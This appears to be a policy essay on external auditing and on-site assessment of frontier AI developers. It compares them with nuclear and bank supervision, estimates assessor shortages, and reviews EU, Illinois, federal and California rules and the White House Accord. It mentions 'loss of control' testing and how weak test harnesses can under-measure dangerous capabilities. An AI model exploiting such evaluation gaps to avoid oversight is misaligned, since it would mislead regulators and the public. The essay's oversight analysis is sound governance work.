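An AI assessor lacks much of what makes a nuclear inspector effective. The inspector checks a slowly changing machine against detailed licence conditions, and the commission can order a plant to shut down. An assessor at Anthropic has no agreed standard to apply and can't stop a training run. The rotation rule doesn't transfer easily either. Seven years is longer than METR, founded in 2022, has existed, and people who share an office can become friends in months. Koivula and Tlaie suggest rotating the organisations that assess a company, as Britain does with the auditors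 of listed companies. At an AI company, each new team would spend much of its first months learning the company's tools.

Large US banks host far more examiners. In May 2012 the New York Times reported that about 110 were based at JPMorgan Chase, some 70 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. None worked in the investment unit that was then running up losses that eventually reached about $6 billion. A large team can have the same "portfolio blindness" as a small one if nobody is assigned to the right department.

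Research on banks also helps to separate the examiner's effect from the bank's, because the law makes federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, at fixed intervals and under the same rules. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare them. It found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, and that state examiners' leniency was associated with more bank failures. It attributed the difference mainly to state examiners' concern for the local economy and partly to their resources, and found no evidence that hopes of a job in banking explained it. This is a reason to worry somewhat less about AI assessors later taking jobs in the industry, and more about which institution they answer to.

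The banks in that study were mostly much smaller than JPMorgan, and their examiners visited rather than being based there. Bank examiners also have legal powers, common rating scales and records that banks must keep in a set form, none of which exists yet for AI. Bank supervision also has a weakness that could affect AI auditing. American banks have some choice of regulator and pay fees to the one they choose. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which critics considered softer. Countrywide came close to failing within a year, and Congress abolished the office in 2010. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to stop AI companies from shopping for a favourable auditor in the same way, and propose a body to supervise the auditors.

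### Are there enough assessors?

The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes outside verification of AI. METR, one of the most prominent, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its six people at Anthropic are more than a tenth of the organisation, and it also has work to do at OpenAI.

Funding is growing quickly. CNBC reports that METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors may pay commitments over several years, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the growth is large. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced $40 million of investment in August.

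Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said the nonprofit had struggled to hire enough researchers despite having the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that most of the expertise sits inside the companies building the models. A nonprofit therefore recruits from the same small group as developers that can offer shares.

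A rough calculation gives an idea of the shortage. Suppose that each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord releases four major models a year, and that each model needs outside assessment in three areas, such as biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. If each of the resulting 72 assessments takes four people six weeks, including preparation and writing, the work adds up to 1,728 person-weeks, or about 38 people working 46 weeks a year. A permanent team of six at each company would add 36 people, for a total of 74. If each company released eight models a year, the total would be about 111.

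These assumptions are invented, and the real need would be higher because launches cluster. If three companies launched in the same month, their assessments alone would need 36 people at once. The total would still be in the low hundreds at most, which is small compared with the thousands of people the developers employ but large compared with the number of specialists available. Most of METR's staff could not replace a biosecurity expert, and some people will be ruled out because they lack a security clearance or have a friendship that creates a conflict of interest.

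Computing would also be expensive. The three researchers on the Hugging Face case used about $400,000 of free credits. ARC Prize's comparison of Astra in two harnesses, at six reasoning settings each, cost about $357,000 for one set of puzzle games. If each of the 72 assessments used $400,000 of computing at list prices, the total would be nearly $29 million a year, a large share of METR's commitments. Six companies paying into Koivula and Tlaie's fund could cover it. If the fund bought computing at the normal price, assessors would not have to accept it as a favour, though they would still need the developer to reserve machines in a busy launch week.

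AI agents can do some of the assessors' reading, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation, but someone has to check their work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors form consortia and subcontract work. This would let METR, for example, bring in SecureBio's biologists instead of hiring its own. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also act as assessors.

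Large consulting firms could add people faster than any of these. Accenture has staff to spare but also has a commercial interest in Claude, while METR takes no fee but struggles to find enough people. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded assessors but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. A reasonable division would give the large firms work that others can check, such as rerunning tests and comparing records with published claims, and leave the judgement about whether a model is safe to assessors with no commercial interest in it.

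Developers could ease the shortage immediately by giving more notice. Assessors often hear of a release only 10 to 14 days ahead, so each must either keep specialists idle or drop other work. A confidential calendar of expected launches, shared three months in advance and updated as plans change, would let the same few specialists assess more models.

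## Should the law require access?

Assessors have so far worked inside AI companies only by invitation. A legal duty to grant access would also apply to developers that don't volunteer. How much it would reduce under-testing depends on the kind of access it requires, because reading a company's documents is very different from using its test harness or questioning its staff.

### European law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and limit serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document completed in July 2025. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies. Meta declined to sign the code.

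According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code requires signatories to have qualified independent assessors evaluate a model. Assessors should receive adequate access, which can include the model's activations, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. However, the code doesn't guarantee them a place in the company's offices or the use of its harness.

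The code exempts a developer from bringing in outside assessors if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find any assessors after reasonable efforts. The second exemption is more worrying, because a company that starts looking two weeks before a launch will probably find nobody free. Despite these exemptions, some technology industry bodies called the outside assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

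Since August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has also allowed the Commission itself to evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when it wants to investigate a serious risk. It can appoint outside experts to do the work. Before it demands access, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing, which would be a simple way to ask how many steps and attempts staff allowed the model.

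*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand, among other things, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access to the model that employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so a developer could not comply by offering a connection too slow for a long cyberattack test. It can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing.

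These powers could cover a developer's harness if the Commission asked for it. But they concern access to the model, so they don't by themselves let an expert sit with the testing team or read its messages. The Commission will use them case by case, and Article 92 does not require it to publish its findings.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI. This doesn't automatically exclude them, but it counts against them, even though working with developers gave them experience that qualifies them for the work.

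### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of these developers. The bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act otherwise resembles the California and New York laws on published safety frameworks.

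The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The company must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may restrict note-taking and copying and may require the auditor to read the material on its premises. The company can therefore impose on-site work as a security measure, but the auditor has no right to demand it.

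The access clause doesn't mention interviews, models or testing tools. An auditor could argue that the harness counts as necessary material, but the company could reply that the auditor's job is only to check compliance with the act. That job includes checking whether the company followed its own safety framework. The hypothetical developer described earlier kept to its own threshold when it released a model it had tested only with the plain harness. Unless its framework also promised strong elicitation, the auditor would have no deviation to report.

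The audit would work better against skipped or late tests. Companies must explain in their frameworks how they assess risks from internal use, and an auditor could check whether the promised assessments took place. But a yearly audit will often come after the release decision it examines.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and material that affects security, but for each redaction it must explain what kind of material it removed and why. Readers would learn more about what was missing than they did after METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI.

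### The bill before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go much further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues. As of 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action beyond the bill's referral to two committees on the day it was introduced.

The bill has two levels of outside scrutiny. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. But these auditors could get access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as records, so they could interview staff and inspect testing tools if the audit reasonably required it.

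Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a federally licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. The assessor would work continuously and report at least every six months. The company would have to give it timely access on request and could impose only reasonable security rules, narrowly tailored to protect the company's secrets. The assessor would have to describe any important limit on its access in its reports.

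The licensed assessor would judge whether the developer's safeguards and risk monitoring were adequate, so it could object to the plain harness even if the company had kept every promise in its framework. But the bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test is awkward because an assessor who can measure how well a model attacks a network may have no sound way to estimate its benefits to medicine.

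The developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the report at the same time, so the developer could not see the finished version first and press for changes. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If a federal or participating state official thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would review it and could read the original. None of the 2026 agreements gives an outsider the role of reviewing redactions.

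Assessors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with a right to a hearing and court review.

Even if the bill passed quickly, access would take time. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 30 June to write the licensing rules. The duty to retain a licensed assessor would begin a year after the first licence went to an organisation with room for a client. If issuing that licence took another six months, the duty would start at the end of 2028. The compliance audits could begin a year earlier, by 1 January 2028.

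### California and the White House Accord

California's two bills mostly concern who the auditors are. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified companies would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. Each body would have set much of its own method, which would have determined its access to developers. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require anyone auditing AI systems under a state law to enrol with a state agency beforehand, and would let the public report misconduct. It would give auditors no new access to a developer's offices, tools or documents.

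Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, reported in September that California had just joined a few other states in adopting independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act could stop states from adding to this patchwork. Trahan's office says the act would prevent states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, and that it is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois.

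The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord, so on-site work can count towards those commitments. However, no signatory is legally required to offer such work or to share a tool.

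| Instrument | When | What the developer may restrict | What the public gets | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Around a model's release; at least 20 business days for most evaluations | Security and confidentiality | Summaries, where needed | The model, in depth; no guaranteed on-site work or harness |
| The Commission's powers | Whenever it opens an evaluation | Very little; experts must keep secrets | No report required by Article 92 | The model, code and infrastructure; tools on demand |
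| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | Notes, copies and removal of material | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Mainly documents, sometimes read on site |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Yearly, from a year after enactment | The same as in Illinois | The same as in Illinois | Documents, staff and systems |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessor | Continuous; reports at least every six months | Only what narrow security rules justify | Redacted report within 30 days; an official can review redactions | Documents, staff and systems, with the firmest basis for on-site work and tools |
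| White House Accord | No legal deadline | Whatever each contract allows | Whatever each contract allows | Whatever each company offers |

### Who should act on the findings?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei used to favour laws that only made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. In 2023 and 2024, he thought the dangers were too unclear for detailed rules, which might create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argued that the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had changed this. He now wants mandatory outside testing of powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

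Amodei compares the system he wants to the one for aircraft. Under it, the government could block or reverse a release if it found the risks unacceptable based on an outside assessment. Under-testing would then matter more, because a low score from a weak harness could clear a model for sale with official approval. Testers would need strong tools and enough time, and the essay's short list of proposals doesn't specify either. Anthropic would also gain if rivals had to bear costs that it already accepts, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

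Leicht wants assessors permanently based inside every leading company, where they would read its Slack channels, look through its logs and ask executives for interviews. He thinks the government should watch the company as a whole, because companies make many dangerous choices, such as how to set up a training run, long before a model is ready to test. That is a good argument for detecting tests run at the wrong stage, and it also addresses the "portfolio blindness" that Brundage and colleagues described.

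He prefers private assessors to government officials because the assessors have the skills and the trust of company staff, and because officials would be more intrusive inside private firms. He would rather have a law, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. Without one, he wants the White House to tell developers that it expects them to admit assessors, and to call a chief executive when something goes wrong. Later, an industry body could set common standards under government guidance.

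This could happen within weeks, faster than any bill could pass. But Leicht admits that it would concentrate power in an objectionable way and that its constitutional basis is doubtful. It would also depend on an administration's continued interest. An assessor who reports a problem to an official with no duty to respond has about as much leverage as one who reports to a company's board.

Others want a public body to supervise the auditors. Amodei would accept private assessors if the government authorised and inspected them, Brundage and colleagues propose a similar supervisor, and the FRONTIER Act would give the job to the new Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to check an earlier finding. None of the other texts comes closer to the repeat measurements that helped in Gujarat. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately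 protected, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. That would reduce the temptation to please a client, but it might also encourage assessors to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves.

Financial auditing has had such a supervisor since 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after Enron collapsed. In 2023, the board's inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The overall rate is probably lower, because the board chooses many audits that look risky. Both sides can cite this finding, since it shows that auditors still cut corners two decades later and that few people would know without inspections.

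The Trump administration prefers companies to regulate themselves. Self-regulation can change as quickly as the technology does, and it avoids writing today's testing methods into law. It also let Anthropic give METR broader access than Illinois will require in 2028. Its weakness is that companies judge whether they have kept their own promises, and OpenAI broke no rule when its November terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

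### Objections to compulsion

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate audit costs about $1 million or more, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation could cost a company as much in one day. The staff time needed to supervise assessors before a launch is a more serious burden, but voluntary assessments require it too. A legal requirement would at least place that burden on competitors as well as on careful companies.

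The shortage of assessors is harder to solve. If every large developer had to hire one at once, some would get inexperienced teams, and the best assessors would spend time on routine compliance instead of dangerous models. Conflict rules would shrink the pool further. Illinois forbids an auditor and a developer to have a financial interest in each other, so Anthropic could not hire Goodfire for this work if it still held its stake in the company. In response to the shortage, Illinois gave the field about 18 months to prepare, and the FRONTIER Act's main duty would not apply until an assessor had spare capacity. A known deadline also gives assessors a reason to hire and train people, unlike a voluntary invitation that might not be repeated.

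*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) warns that audits can become a formality. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. The researchers found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers, partly because the law left employers to judge whether it covered their tools. Illinois avoids that fault by using thresholds for revenue and computing power, but its audits could still become a formality because the auditor checks a framework that the company wrote. The audit duty remained contentious among some industry groups, according to *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, a note by the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary.

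Voluntary schemes can become formalities too. If a company invites an assessor for six weeks and allows only a list of approved questions, the assessor's report may reassure people more than it should. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the disclosures about test tools and budgets that OpenAI recommends.

A few bodies could also end up controlling oversight. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single official would license every assessor of the largest developers and could revoke those licences. A hostile administration could use that power against an assessor that had embarrassed a company it favoured, and a lax one could tolerate weak assessors. For this reason, Amodei wants protection against political favouritism. The bill provides some checks, including a yearly report from Congress's audit office on the assessors' independence. State attorneys general could also request the assessors'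 reports.

The voluntary system is also concentrated, since two companies have chosen nearly all the on-site assessors. Leicht thinks assessors are more likely to grow too close to developers while the companies can refuse them access, and he expects them to become more critical once they have an official mandate. But in the study of US banks, the more lenient examiners were state officials, so a mandate helps only if the agency supervising the assessors wants them to report problems.

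Perhaps the hardest objection is that companies would write less down. If an outsider can demand a memo about a dropped test, a cautious manager may discuss the test by telephone instead. Auditors would then find no trace of the discussion, and the company's own engineers would lose a record they needed. The risk exists in voluntary schemes too, but it should be greater where the record could lead to a fine or a suspended model.

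A law that requires access should also protect the records. Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by the state from public-records requests. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar exemption and let assessors interview staff, who may remember things nobody wrote down. Illinois also protects employees who report violations in good faith, though that may not cover an engineer who tells an assessor about a poor test that broke no rule.

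These measures make candour less risky, but they don't create a record where none exists. A legislature could require developers to log every safety evaluation automatically, with its date, harness, budget and result, and to keep the logs for several years. Managers could still hold difficult conversations in private, but an assessor could see, for example, that staff had allowed the model only 20 steps. The logs would also give voluntary assessors a reliable record to request.
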